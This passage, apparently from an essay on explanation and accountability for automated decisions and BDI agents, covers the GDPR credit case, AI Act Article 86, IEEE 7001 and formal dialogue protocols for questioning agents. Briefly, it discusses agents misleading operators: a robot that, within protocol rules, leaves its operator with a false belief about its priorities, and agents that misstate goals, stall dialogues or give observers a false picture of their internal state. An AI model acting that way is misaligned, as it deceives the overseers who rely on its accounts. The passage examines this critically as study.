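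If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. The judges therefore set different standards for the same explanation, depending on whether it goes to the customer or to the authority or court.

The case also provides a little evidence about follow-up questions. The customer could ask her most pointed question only after she got the first answer. She wanted to know why an agency that rated her credit as very good had led the operator to reject her. The Court held that the agency must explain any such difference. Still, the question arose because the first answer appeared not to match the facts, and an accurate first answer might have made it unnecessary. The exchange was also much slower than a conversation,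 since an Austrian court found in her favour in October 2019 and the Court of Justice gave its judgment more than five years later.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people adversely affected by a decision that an organisation made using the output of a high-risk AI system. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions in which a human took part. The organisation that used the system must provide the explanation, which in a case like the Austrian one would be the phone operator. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

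It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply to credit scoring. The EU postponed several parts of the Act in July 2026, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the remaining provisions not already in force, which include Article 86, apply from 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk was postponed to 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. A lender could argue that the right does not cover credit scoring until then, though the wording also supports applying it from August 2026.

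Neither the GDPR nor Article 86 of the AI Act sets up a dialogue for the person affected. Under the GDPR, that person may request access again at reasonable intervals, ask for a human to intervene, and contest the decision. Regulators have more power to follow up. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, begin a "structured dialogue" with a model's provider before the Commission formally requests information. If the information is insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself, and the Commission can request access to the source code.

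For robots and other autonomous systems, the engineering standard IEEE 7001, published in 2021, defines separate scales of transparency, from 0 to 5, for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, level 1 calls for documentation. At level 3, users can ask for a brief explanation of what the system has just done, and at level 4 they can ask what it would do in a given situation. Level 5 calls for a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs. The scale for accident investigators mainly covers recorded data, and its higher levels add the system's decisions and the reasons for them.

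A buyer can use IEEE 7001 to specify the transparency levels it wants, and an assessor can use it to grade a finished system. The standard does not specify which level is enough for a given robot, and a high score does not oblige anyone to answer questions. It ranks interactive explanation above documentation for users, but this ranking is a committee's judgment about what users need. It would take experiments to show that users understand more at level 3 than at level 1.

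### One refusal, five askers

Applied to Maria's loan, these rules and the bank's own needs produce quite different answers from a single set of facts:

| Who asks | What the answer is for | An answer that would do | What the asker can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria, under the GDPR | Deciding whether to contest the refusal | The four facts used, and that debts under €4,000 would have changed the result | Give her view, ask for human intervention, contest |
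| An American applicant with the same file | Learning the principal reasons | "Existing debt" and "length of residence" | Ask for the reasons if the notice omitted them |
| A data protection authority | Checking the account and weighing any trade secrets | The points for every band of every factor, and the threshold | Demand more information, order disclosure |
| The bank's auditor | Judging whether the threshold is sound | Repayment records for borrowers on either side of 200 | Order further analysis, recommend a new threshold |
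| An engineer looking for a fault | Checking that the program ran as designed | The logged inputs, the points awarded and the version of the rules | Inspect or rerun the program |

Most of these answers would be insufficient for a different asker. The engineer's log would not be a concise explanation for Maria, and the sentence about her debts would not help the auditor judge whether 200 is a sensible threshold. All five askers are concerned with credit, so the field alone can't explain why they need different answers. A better explanation is what each asker is entitled to do next.

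That is good evidence for the first half of the claim, but the rules only show what institutions demand, and an institution can demand the wrong thing. The Court of Justice reasoned that explaining how different personal data would have affected a decision could help a customer contest it, though it had no test results showing that customers who receive such an explanation understand the decision better or contest it more successfully.

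The table supports the second half less strongly. A bank that knew who was asking could prepare five documents in advance and never hold a conversation. This would fail only if the asker's purpose were unknown or changed after the first answer.

### Accounts inside an organisation of agents

In research on multi-agent systems, Amit Chopra and Munindar Singh proposed something similar to preparing the documents in advance. Designers would write down accountability requirements, which specify what each party may expect of another. Cranefield and colleagues report two of Chopra and Singh's examples. In one, a food company must keep certain tracking information and give it to a regulator on demand. In the other, a person who has accepted a meeting invitation is accountable for turning up. The food company's requirement specifies both who may ask and what the answer contains. Cranefield and colleagues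 say it is unclear whether such requirements need anything beyond existing methods for representing norms and commitments.

In Chopra and Singh's approach, accountability follows from the norm. An agent that breaks one may have to account for it and may incur a sanction. Baldoni and colleagues think sanctions are of little use when an agent did its best and something outside its control went wrong. To create the channels missing from systems like the cash machine, they make accountability an explicit part of the organisation's design, in the form of an agreement:

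$$AA(x, y, r, u)$$

Here $x$ is the account-giver, $y$ is the account-taker, $u$ is the task, and $r$ is the condition that must be met before $y$ may ask for an account. Each agreement has an account template that specifies how to request an account, what it must contain and, optionally, what someone must do in response.

The agreement is inactive until $r$ occurs, when it becomes ready, meaning that the account-taker may ask. A request obliges the account-giver to reply. The reply makes the agreement ready again, so the account-taker can keep asking for as long as the agreement remains active.

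A right to ask is of little use if the account-giver doesn't know the answer. Baldoni and colleagues illustrate their solution with a bakery, where Mike kneads the dough, Bart heats the oven and bakes, and Sheila sells the bread. Sheila's price depends on the type of flour, which only Mike knows. Under two agreements, Bart may ask Mike about the kneading at any time, and Sheila may ask Bart about the baking process once the owner has authorised her. When Sheila asks, Bart gives her the information, first requesting it from Mike if he doesn't have it.

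They generalise this into a tree. An agent can account for a task if it is responsible for the task, or if it can get an account of each part from an agent responsible for it. They prove by induction that when every basic task has a responsible agent and the agreements form such a tree, a chain of agreements leads from the top to each part of the work. The phone contract case lacked a reliable chain. The operator made the decision, but the credit agency held the reasons, and the information it gave the customer did not fit the outcome.

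To handle failures, the designers attach a remedy to the template. In one programmed example, several companies are building a house, and the contractor fails to prepare the site. The failure itself counts as a request, so the contractor must give the engineer an error code. If the code indicates flooding, the engineer has the water removed and construction continues. If it indicates archaeological remains, the engineer has them removed and resets the goal so that the contractor can try again. Another example gives the recipient more choice. A truck driver whose partner is late may ask for the reason and a list of the roads affected, then choose another route.

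Baldoni and colleagues implemented all this as an extension of JaCaMo, a platform for programming organisations of BDI agents. They also prove that the account of a failure is available to the agent in charge of recovery. However, agents can still ignore an obligation, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the template contains the items the recipient needs. The examples show that the design can be programmed, but they don't measure how often failures in a working organisation match the templates written for them.

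### Does a fixed template remove the need for questions?

A single code can be a sufficient explanation for a failure that the designer foresaw. For example, an engineer at a building site who has two remedies needs to know only which one applies, so asking the contractor to elaborate would waste time.

Suppose that preparation stops because a neighbour disputes the boundary of the plot. No code covers this, and neither remedy would help. The engineer can ask again because the agreement is still active, but the template specifies the same item as before. Asking again is useful when the facts have changed, as when a driver asks for an update on a delay, but much less so when the account-taker finds the first answer inadequate and wants a different kind.

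A template designed for recovery may also be inadequate for judging conduct. The engineer can work out what to do from the answer "flooding", but the owner of the house may want to know why the contractor had no pumps on a site next to a river, which is a request for a justification. A designer could add a field for precautions taken, and later another for why the contractor thought those precautions were enough, but each addition is a guess about what somebody will ask. Baldoni and colleagues acknowledge a similar regress in their recovery plans, since a remedy can fail and need another remedy, and the designer has to stop somewhere.

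Fixing an explanation's content in advance moves most of the negotiation to design time. For credit decisions, Regulation B specifies what a notice must contain, which makes notices easy to write and check but leaves an applicant with little recourse if "length of residence" doesn't answer her question. The GDPR requires "meaningful" information without settling the details, and a dispute over a €10 contract then occupied several courts for years. Austrian law excluded access, as a general rule, wherever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice held that authorities and courts must weigh the interests case by case instead of settling the matter in advance.

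The move to design time also changes who negotiates. In Baldoni and colleagues' organisations, an agent accepts the duty to give accounts when it commits to a role, so it has at least agreed to the terms. Maria had no part in deciding what her bank would tell her, so she needs a right to ask any question that the people who decided failed to anticipate.

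## Dialogue protocols and what has been proved about them

A right to ask further questions is of little use if the agent answers them all without reaching the point that puzzles the operator, or if the exchange keeps repeating itself. A dialogue protocol is a set of rules about which utterances may follow which, and its designers can sometimes prove that neither will happen. Dennis and Oren proved results of this kind for their method of questioning a BDI agent.

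### The program and the two speakers

Their agent runs on SimpleBDI, a language they kept as small as possible to make the proofs manageable. A SimpleBDI plan has a guard, a list of beliefs to add or remove, and at most one action. Goals are just beliefs with special names. To carry out two actions in a row, a programmer writes two plans, and the first adds a placeholder belief that the guard of the second requires. The state of the running program at any moment is

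$$E = \langle \mathcal{B},\ \Pi,\ \geq,\ \pi,\ \tau_e,\ a_{ex},\ stage \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of current beliefs, $\Pi$ is the plan library, $\geq$ ranks the plans, $\pi$ is the selected plan, $\tau_e$ is the list of perceptions still to come, and $a_{ex}$ is the action the agent has carried out. The last item, $stage$, has three possible values:

- Perception: the program takes the next batch of perceptions and updates its beliefs.
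- Plan selection: it finds the plans whose guards hold and picks the highest-ranked, choosing at random if several tie. If no guard holds, it picks the empty plan.
- Execution: it makes the belief changes that the plan specifies and performs the action.

Each stage takes one time step, so in the cycle that matters for the stopped rover, the program perceives at time 15, selects at 16 and executes at 17. The trace is the sequence of these states.

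Each speaker in the dialogue holds three traces, $\langle M, O, \overline{O} \rangle$. $M$ is the speaker's own version of what happened in the run. $O$ is its model of the other speaker's version, and $\overline{O}$ records what the other speaker has denied. $O$ and $\overline{O}$ start empty and grow as the other speaker makes assertions. They make precise the shared information that Cranefield and colleagues expected a series of queries to build.

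### What the speakers may say

The protocol has 17 moves, counting positive and negative versions separately. An utterance stays open until a move in the last column closes it.

| Move | When a speaker may make it | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Why didn't action A happen? | At the start | "It did", or "Why do you think it happened?" |
| Why did action A happen? | At the start, or in reply to the question above | "It didn't", or the plan that produced the action |
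| The program selected plan P | In reply to a question about an action or belief, or to a claim that it selected another plan | Acceptance, "Why P?", a rival plan, "P is not in my library", or a claim about which plan ranks higher |
| Why P? | After a claim that the program selected P | A statement about every belief in P's guard |
| Belief B held from one time to another | In reply to "Why P?" | Acceptance, "Why B?", or a denial |
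| Belief B did not hold | In reply to a claim that it did | Acceptance, or "Why not B?" |
| Why B? or Why not B? | After the matching claim | The perception or plan that added or removed B |

The remaining moves, such as acceptances and reports of a perception, need no reply. Speakers may assert only what their own trace contains and may not make the same move twice. Turns have no fixed order, so a speaker can justify a plan one belief at a time or list the whole guard at once. The dialogue ends when no utterance is open.

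Each speaker then looks for disagreements by comparing $M$ with the other two traces. There are five kinds:

- Beliefs: the other speaker has asserted a belief that $M$ lacks at that time, or denied one that $M$ contains. In symbols, $\mathcal{B}^{O}[T] \not\subseteq \mathcal{B}^{M}[T]$ or $\overline{\mathcal{B}}[T] \cap \mathcal{B}^{M}[T] \neq \emptyset$.
- Plan libraries and priorities: one speaker has a plan that the other lacks, or they rank two plans differently.
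- Selected plans: they differ over which plan the program selected at a given time.
- Perceptions: they differ over what arrived from outside.
- Actions: they differ over what the agent did.

An empty entry never counts as a disagreement. The speakers must have said something that conflicts.

### Twelve utterances about a stopped rover

The operator opens by asking why the rover did not make its second drive at time 17. Under the rules, questions commit nobody to anything, so neither speaker's record changes. The rover replies by asking why the operator thinks the drive happened.

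In the third utterance, the operator names the plan for the second drive and claims that the program selected it at time 16. This claim is the first entry in the rover's model of the operator's trace. The entry includes the plan's guard, so the rover can tell that they mean the same plan. The rover asks why the program would have selected it, and the operator has to vouch for each of the three beliefs in the guard.

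The operator first asserts that the rover was at the waypoint from time 14 until at least 16, and the rover agrees. The operator then asserts that the rover had the goal of reaching the sampling site from time 11, and the rover agrees again. After these eight utterances, both records contain the position and the goal. This rules out two of the histories that could have produced a stationary rover, one in which it lost its goal and one in which it failed to register its arrival.

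In the ninth utterance, the operator claims that the terrain was safe from time 6 until at least time 16. The rover replies that it was not safe from time 15, which makes their disagreement explicit. When the operator asks why, the rover answers that it perceived the change at time 15. This twelfth utterance ends the dialogue because a report of a perception needs no reply.

The operator is entitled to an explanation but does the explaining for most of this exchange. The rover offers no reason of its own until the tenth utterance. Under Cranefield and colleagues' definition, "why do you think it happened?" would not be a valid reply to the operator's question, and the deadline would keep approaching while the operator worked through the guard.

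The rover could also have answered much sooner. The opening question names the drive that the operator expected, and only one plan in the rover's library produces that drive. Two of the three beliefs in that plan's guard held, so the rover had enough information to reply at once that it had perceived unsafe terrain at time 15. It couldn't know whether the operator was thinking of the same plan or had a different idea of where the rover was. The middle of the dialogue checks these possibilities, and the extra length would be justified if one of them turned out to be the problem.

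### A dispute over priority

Dennis and Oren's other example takes five utterances. A robot inspects a site such as a nuclear waste store. Both the walls and the barrels are due for inspection, and the robot inspects the barrels. The operator asks why it didn't inspect the wall at time 14, and the robot asks why it should have. The operator names the wall plan as the one selected at time 13, and the robot names the barrel plan instead. The dialogue ends when the operator claims that the wall plan has precedence.

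The two plans rank equally in the robot's library, so the robot can now tell where the disagreement lies, but the operator, who asked the question, can't. Dennis and Oren regard telling the operator this as outside the dialogue but "easily done", whereas an account-taker would consider it the main point of the exchange.

The two plans in the example rank equally, so the program picks one at random. In Dennis and Oren's conference version (2021), the barrel plan ranked higher, which gave the robot a reason for its choice. A faithful explanation of the tied case would be that both plans applied and the program chose at random, but no move in the protocol expresses this. The later rules let a speaker claim precedence for a plan that ranks equal to its rival, and the listener then records it as ranking strictly higher. A robot that followed the rules could therefore leave the operator with a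 false belief about its priorities.

### Replies, endings and root causes

Dennis and Oren prove that a speaker can always reply to an open utterance, by going through the moves one at a time. If someone has claimed that the program selected a plan, then that plan's guard held in their trace, so they can vouch for each belief in it. If they have claimed that a belief held, something must have added it, either a perception or an earlier plan, and they can cite whichever it was. (In one of the paper's tables, the question "why B?" refers to the start of the period when B held, and in another to the end. Only the start works, because that is when something changed.)

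They also prove that every dialogue ends, given a finite number of plans with finite guards. A plan selected one step earlier explains an action, a set of beliefs explains the plan, and a perception or a still earlier plan explains a belief. Each chain of questions therefore goes back in time and must stop by time 0. The speakers can stay at the same moment only by naming rival plans. Each speaker has selected only one plan for that moment and can't repeat it, so there can't be a third rival.

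The most important result for explanation is that if the two traces contain different actions at some time, there is a dialogue that ends with a root cause: a plan missing from someone's library, a claim about priority, or a perception. The proof relies on different actions requiring different plans. If the speakers agree on which plans exist and how they rank, they must disagree about a belief in a guard. That belief came from a perception or from an earlier plan, and the same argument applies to the earlier plan.

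The wording "there is a dialogue" means that at least one dialogue will find the cause, but others may not. Random choice also complicates the idea of a root cause. Two speakers with identical libraries, beliefs and perceptions could end up with different actions if the program broke a tie differently in each trace. Their dialogue could still end in a claim of precedence, even though they rank the plans the same way.

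Programs other than BDI agents can use the same approach. *Explainable Reasoning for Rule based AI* applies a turn-based dialogue to a system that gives Covid advice. One of its rules is that people can meet friends if they are vaccinated and have no symptoms. The system concludes that Jack can meet friends, because it has a record of his vaccination and can't prove that he has symptoms. A user who knew that Jack had a cough would disagree, and questions about each step would reveal that the system had no record of it.

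### How long a dialogue can get

Dennis and Oren put the maximum number of moves at

$$O(g^{Tk})$$

where $g$ is the number of beliefs in a guard, $T$ is the number of time steps and $k$ is the number of plans. They describe this as polynomial in the size of the plan library and the guards. That is true of $g$ if the other two numbers are fixed, but the formula is exponential in the number of plans and in time. For the rover, with three beliefs in its largest guard, four plans and 17 time steps, $g^{Tk}$ is $3^{68}$, or about $3 \times 10^{32}$. The printed dialogue has 12 utterances.

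The formula is based on the way a dialogue branches at every "why this plan?", where each belief in the guard can start its own line of questions. Explaining a belief can lead to an earlier plan with its own guard, so the dialogue can branch again. Suppose every guard has three beliefs, and the plan in each cycle adds all three beliefs needed in the next. A speaker who traced every belief back separately through ten cycles would make $3 + 3^2 + \dots + 3^{10} = 88{,}572$ statements about beliefs.

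Nearly all of these would be repeats. The ten cycles involve ten plans with three beliefs each, so there are only 30 different statements to make. The ban on repeated moves limits the speaker to those 30, and one answer closes every question it answers. If "why B?" and "why C?" both lead to the same earlier plan, the speaker needs to name that plan only once.

Counting distinct moves in this way gives a much lower limit than the published one. Each speaker has one selected plan per cycle, each guard has at most $g$ beliefs, and each statement about a belief can attract only a few different replies. If speakers always state the whole period for which a belief held, the length of a dialogue grows at most in proportion to $g \times T$, regardless of the size of the library. Dennis and Oren are therefore right that dialogues stay within a polynomial limit, but this is because repetition is banned,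 and their formula does not take full account of that ban.

The ban on repeating questions doesn't hinder a program, because it retains every answer. A person who forgot an answer from twenty utterances ago would want to ask again, but the rules don't allow it.

### Asking only where one disagrees

A dialogue within this limit can still be tedious. Dennis and Oren generated many dialogues and printed two compact ones because they "make sense" intuitively. Others contain digressions that look redundant to a human reader, since the basic rules allow a speaker to question beliefs that both sides share. For example, the rover could have asked why the operator thought it was at the waypoint. That would have led to the first drive, then to its guard, and eventually to the message requesting a sample, even though both sides agreed on every step.

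To avoid this, Dennis and Oren add a strategy under which speakers may ask "why?" only about something that conflicts with their own trace, and must ask whenever they can. If several questions are possible, they choose one at random. For example, a speaker who expected the second drive may ask why it didn't happen, but if both speakers believe that the rover was at the waypoint, neither may ask why the other believes it. Dennis and Oren prove that a reply is still always possible.

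The strategy misses cases where the operator predicts the right action for the wrong reason. Suppose the operator expects the rover to stop because of a low battery, but it stops because of the terrain. Neither trace contains a drive, so the actions match. The strategy therefore gives the operator nothing to ask about, and the root-cause result doesn't apply. The next time the rover meets rough ground with a full battery, the operator may wrongly expect it to keep driving.

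Finding this kind of error takes what Dennis and Oren call a confirmatory dialogue, in which a speaker asks "why?" at every opportunity to check that both sides reasoned in the same way. Such a dialogue might have to cover the full traces, and they leave finding a shorter version to future work. Confirming an understanding can therefore take far more questions than the few needed to locate a known disagreement, so an operator has to decide what the questions are for before choosing which to ask.

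### An illustration: finding a difference by halving

A simple search problem, which is not part of Dennis and Oren's protocol, shows why fewer questions may be needed when they can depend on earlier answers. Suppose that two traces of 1,024 steps each agree at step 1 and differ at step 1,024. There must then be at least one step where they agree that is immediately followed by a step where they differ.

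The first comparison is at step 512. If the traces agree there, a change must lie between steps 512 and 1,024, and if they differ, between steps 1 and 512. Either way, the traces agree at the start of the remaining interval and differ at its end. Comparing them at the middle of each remaining interval cuts it to about 256 steps, then 128, and so on. Ten comparisons are enough to find two neighbouring steps where the traces agree at the first and differ at the second.

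Someone who had to write all the questions in advance would need to ask about each of the 1,022 steps in between, because the change could be anywhere. The saving in questions comes entirely from choosing each one based on the previous answer.

The method finds one change from agreement to disagreement, which may not be the first. Suppose the traces diverge at step 40, agree again from step 90, and diverge permanently at step 700. They agree at step 512, so the search continues in the second half and finds only the divergence at step 700. The method also finds where the traces diverge without explaining why. Dennis and Oren's dialogue instead follows causes, from an action to a plan and then to the plan's guard, so each answer is part of the explanation.

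The rover could also solve the problem with a single message, by sending all 1,024 steps to a program on the operator's side that could compare them quickly. Asking ten questions instead reduces the amount of reading, which matters a great deal if the operator is a person but very little if it is another program. Similarly, the proofs about Dennis and Oren's protocol show that a dialogue can find the source of a disagreement, but they don't show that adequate answers need a dialogue. They leave open whether a well-chosen report could do the same.

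### What the proofs take for granted

Both speakers in the implementation are programs, including the one labelled "human" in the printed dialogues. Dennis and Oren run the same kind of agent twice with different perceptions, look for a point where the actions diverge, and generate a dialogue between the two programs. The "human" program therefore has a complete trace of its own run, with every belief and plan choice at each time step, whereas a real operator has only an expectation and perhaps a few reasons for it.

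The proofs also require both speakers to apply the rules of SimpleBDI without error. They may have different plans or perceptions, but they can't forget a belief or overlook a plan that applies. The guarantee that a reply is always possible covers speakers whose beliefs all have a recorded origin. An operator who thought the terrain was safe because it looked flat on last year's map would have no permitted answer if the rover asked why, since the answer must be a perception or a plan.

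One run of the dialogue may uncover only one disagreement. If the operator was wrong about both the terrain and the ranking of two plans, the exchange could end once the mistake about the terrain was found. Dennis and Oren assume that the speakers then update their beliefs and start again, but they don't specify how. This is a considerable gap for an account of explanation, because the operator would learn something through that update. The speakers can't change their minds during the dialogue either, since it has no move for withdrawing a claim.

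Dennis and Oren expect the system to improve people's understanding, but they leave evaluating it with users of different levels of expertise to future work. They do not address how to translate formal moves into ordinary language, and they describe adapting the method to fuller BDI languages as non-trivial.

Dennis and Oren also assume honesty, in that speakers may assert only what is in their own trace. This rule lets them prove that each speaker's model of the other stays accurate throughout the dialogue if it was accurate at the start. The rule is hard to enforce in systems built by different organisations. In *Argument Schemes and Dialogue Protocols*, McBurney and Parsons point out that an agent's stated goals may not be its real ones, that buggy code can make an agent act against its own goals, and that a participant may join a dialogue only to delay or distract another. They also cite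 a result by Michael Wooldridge that a sufficiently clever agent can always give an outside observer a false picture of its internal state.

Their example of how badly questioning can go is a human one, the CIA's questioning of Yuri Nosenko, who defected from the Soviet Union to the United States in 1964. He claimed to have seen the KGB's files on Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin, and said that the Soviet Union had no part in the killing. The CIA alternated between treating him well and interrogating him in solitary confinement, and officially accepted him as genuine in 1969. In 2007, an officer who had worked on the case from the start was still arguing that Nosenko was a plant. Neither side's questions and answers could be taken at face value, because the CIA also had reasons to hide from the KGB whether it believed him.

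An operator questioning a BDI agent has an advantage over the CIA if someone other than the agent holds a copy of the trace, because the operator can then check the rover's statement about time 15 against it. Without an independent copy, the proof that the operator's model is accurate depends on the rover obeying the rule.

McBurney and Parsons also list several purposes for follow-up questions. A questioner may want to clarify the explanation or an earlier response, bring out hidden assumptions, work out what else accepting the explanation would commit them to, expose inconsistencies, or contest the explanation outright. Dennis and Oren's protocol doesn't support all of these. Its moves cover disputes about what happened and what caused it, but an operator can't use them to ask what "safe" means or whether a rover ought to stop whenever it is unsure.

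### Dialogues that end when someone understands

The philosopher Douglas Walton's explanation dialogues start instead from a fact that both parties accept but one of them doesn't understand. According to *Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues* (Arioua and Croitoru, 2015), the explainer begins by asserting the fact, and the other party, the explainee, asks for an explanation. The explainer either attempts one or admits to having none. The explainee then acknowledges understanding or asks for more.

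In the rover example, the agreed fact would be that the rover stopped. The rover might explain that it had no applicable plan, and the operator might reply that this is still unclear and ask the rover to explain that too. The roles never reverse as they do in Dennis and Oren's protocol, so the operator doesn't have to defend an expectation before hearing a reason. The drawback is that the operator can report a failure to understand but can't dispute an explanation they do understand, for example by saying that the terrain was safe.

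Arioua and Croitoru extend the system so that the parties can switch to another type of dialogue at any suitable point, such as an argument in which the explainee challenges the explanation. They also add two records. One lists the statements the explainer is committed to, so that contradictions show up. The other lists what the explainee does not yet understand. A request for an explanation adds an item to this second list, and an acknowledgement removes the item.

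The second record also rules out circular explanations, because the explainer may not use an item that is still on the list to explain anything. A rover that said it stopped because it selected the empty plan could not then say it selected that plan because it stopped. The formal definition of a valid reply does not rule out such circularity. Arioua and Croitoru prove that every dialogue ends if each fact has finitely many explanations and each explanation has finitely many parts. A ban on repetition helps guarantee this, as in Dennis and Oren's proof, and so does a rule that an explainee who has acknowledged understanding can't take it back. Arioua and Croitoru concede that this rule may be restrictive, since people can think they understand something when they don't.

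The dialogue counts as successful when the list is empty. This measures what the explainee has said, and Arioua and Croitoru accept that nobody can be sure the explainee has understood. A bored operator could empty the list by acknowledging everything. Walton's later version addresses this by switching to an examination, in which the explainer tests the explainee. After hearing about the terrain, the operator might have to predict what the rover would do at the next waypoint if its sensors detected loose rock. A wrong prediction would show that the operator had acknowledged the explanation without fully understanding it.

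*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (2023) presents a related protocol in which the explainee asks about a claim, receives an argument for it, and can then query other claims. The dialogue ends when both parties declare that they understand. The paper contrasts the aim of understanding with persuasion, where the explainer wants the explainee to accept the claim. This distinction matters for accountability because an operator may fully understand the rover's reasons and still judge them inadequate. A protocol that treated continued disagreement as a failure to explain would pressure the account-taker to give in.

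### Experts who explain while they decide

All these dialogues take place after the event. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) instead builds explanation into decision-making. Several experts, who may be people or programs, know different things about a case and try to agree on a recommendation. The researchers based the game's rules on an analysis of what medical experts need when they confer.

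The game distinguishes three requests, each with its own type of reply. A speaker asks for an explanation when they accept a statement but do not understand why it is true, for a justification when they are not convinced that it is true, and for a clarification when they want to know what a term means. Dennis and Oren's protocol can express these requests only as "why?", if at all. For example, an operator who accepts that the terrain was unsafe but wonders how it became so needs an explanation, while one who doubts the rover's sensors needs a justification. In the twelve-utterance dialogue, both operators would ask the same question and get the same answer.

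The researchers illustrate the game with an invented discussion of a 48-year-old patient with fatigue, weight gain and dry skin. A clinical psychologist suggests depression, and a general practitioner asks for a justification. An endocrinologist proposes hypothyroidism instead, citing the dry skin and a family history of autoimmune disease. The psychologist is largely persuaded and recommends testing three hormone levels, including T3, and the general practitioner adds a blood count.

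The endocrinologist then agrees to everything except the T3 test and suggests closing the discussion. The general practitioner consents, but the psychologist refuses because nobody has dealt with T3. The endocrinologist asks why the test is needed, hears the answer and explains why it can wait. All three then agree to stop, after 19 contributions. The others were about to close the discussion without this explanation, and the psychologist obtained it by refusing.

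There is a stronger case that dialogue is necessary in the medical discussion than in the rover example. The rover had a complete reason for stopping before anyone asked, and the problem was how to convey it. When the medical discussion starts, there is no recommendation to explain, and no participant has all the knowledge that will go into it. The experts could circulate written opinions, but they would still have to respond to one another before they could agree.

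Shaheen and colleagues built a web application for the game and asked users about it in a formative study, which designers use to check and improve a prototype. They report that the game meets the experts' needs for collaboration. A different study would be needed to find out whether it leads to better diagnoses or helps people outside the discussion understand them.

The experts are colleagues, and nothing in their discussion makes one accountable to another. The discussion would become useful for accountability later, if the patient asked why nobody had ordered a T3 test. The researchers intend the recorded explanations to answer such questions, and the record would contain both the psychologist's reason for wanting the test and the endocrinologist's reason for leaving it out.

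## Questions that name an alternative: a simulation and a survey

The operator's first question to the rover named the drive that never happened, which was almost enough for an immediate answer. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) presents a method for giving immediate answers to contrastive questions, which have the form "why did you do X instead of F?" F is the foil, the alternative that the asker compares with what the agent did.

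Davies and Esfandiari, whose method is similar, consider it a drawback of explanation by dialogue that a user may have to ask a long chain of "why?" questions before reaching the decisive factor. If naming an alternative in the question leads directly to that factor, a single answer could achieve much of what Cranefield and colleagues expected from a series of queries.

### Desires, beliefs and valuings

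Winikoff's method uses a goal-plan tree, a diagram of the ways an agent's program lets it reach a goal. The main goal is at the top, smaller goals branch off below it, and actions are at the tips. Under some goals, the agent has to complete every branch, in a set order or in any order. Under others, it chooses one branch from those whose conditions hold. These conditions serve the same purpose as the guards on the rover's plans.

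The running example comes from *Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues. An agent that wants coffee has three options. The kitchen has a free machine that makes bad coffee and needs a staff card. A colleague, Ann, has a machine in her office that makes decent coffee, but the agent can use it only when she is there. A shop sells very good coffee, which costs money. If the agent chooses the kitchen, it must get a card, go there and get the coffee, in that order. It can use its own card or a colleague's, which is another choice further down the tree.

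The answers contain three kinds of reason, based on the psychologist Bertram Malle's work on how people explain their behaviour. A desire is a goal the agent was pursuing. A belief is a condition that made the agent's choice possible, or an unmet condition that ruled out another option. A valuing is a positive or negative feeling about an action or its outcome, which the program represents as a preference between options. Beliefs alone can't explain why the agent chose one option over another when the conditions for both were met.

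People seem to want explanations that include valuings. In one survey by Winikoff and colleagues, 109 people ranked five explanations of the agent's behaviour, and the two that did best both included valuings. One combined a valuing with beliefs, and the other compared the chosen coffee with particular alternatives. A vague valuing alone, "This is the best possible coffee available", came last in two of the three groups. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, again found a preference for valuings, as well as evidence that explanations with only one reason are too short.

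### From six reasons to two

Suppose the agent gets its own card when a colleague's card is also available, the agent has money, and Ann is out. If someone asks why it got its own card and the method doesn't look for a contrast, the answer contains all six reasons in the table. The other columns show which reasons remain when the question names a foil.

| Reason | "...instead of a colleague's card?" | "...instead of going to the shop?" |
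|---|---|---|
| Desire: get kitchen coffee | Removed | Kept |
| Belief: a staff card was available | Removed | Kept |
| Belief: the agent had its own card | Kept | Kept |
| Belief: Ann was not in her office | Removed | Kept |
| Valuing: own card preferred to a colleague's | Kept | Kept |
| Valuing: kitchen coffee preferred to shop coffee | Removed | Kept |

The middle column is Winikoff's example. The agent can get coffee from the kitchen with either card, so its reasons for choosing the kitchen can't explain why it took one card rather than the other. The method finds the point in the tree where the two actions diverge, here the choice of card, and discards the reasons that belong higher up. The two remaining reasons are that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

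The right-hand column applies the same definitions to a different foil, going to the shop. This option branches off from getting a card at the top of the tree, so there is nothing higher up to discard. Some of the six reasons are irrelevant to this question. Ann's absence, for example, has no bearing on a choice between the kitchen and the shop, but the method keeps this reason because it rules out a third option at the same branching point. How much a contrastive question shortens the answer therefore depends heavily on which foil it names.

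The method also drops the conditions that earlier actions required. Winikoff justifies this with the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation, by which someone who asks about X implies that X was the first thing that surprised them. That is reasonable if the asker watched the whole run, but less safe for an account-taker who arrives after something has gone wrong and has seen only the result.

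### When the question leaves the foil out

If someone asks only "why did you do X?", the method works out the answer for every valid foil and combines them:

$$\mathcal{E}^{T}_{X/?} = \bigcup_{f \in vf(X)} \mathcal{E}^{T}_{X/f}$$

Here $T$ is the sequence of actions the agent performed, $vf(X)$ is the set of valid foils for $X$, and $\mathcal{E}^{T}_{X/f}$ is the set of reasons for doing $X$ instead of $f$. Roughly, a valid foil is an action the agent didn't perform but could have performed instead of $X$ at that point. The method removes a reason only if every valid foil would remove it.

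This rule is cautious, and in the coffee example it doesn't shorten the answer. The valid foils for the agent getting its own card are getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. The answer for the shop alone includes all six reasons, so the combined answer is as long as the full one. For a shorter answer, the asker would have to name the foil or the agent would have to guess it.

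The method cannot explain why the rover stopped, because it explains actions and a rover that selects the empty plan performs none. A designer would first have to make a small change to the rover's program, adding staying put to the tree as an action with its own conditions.

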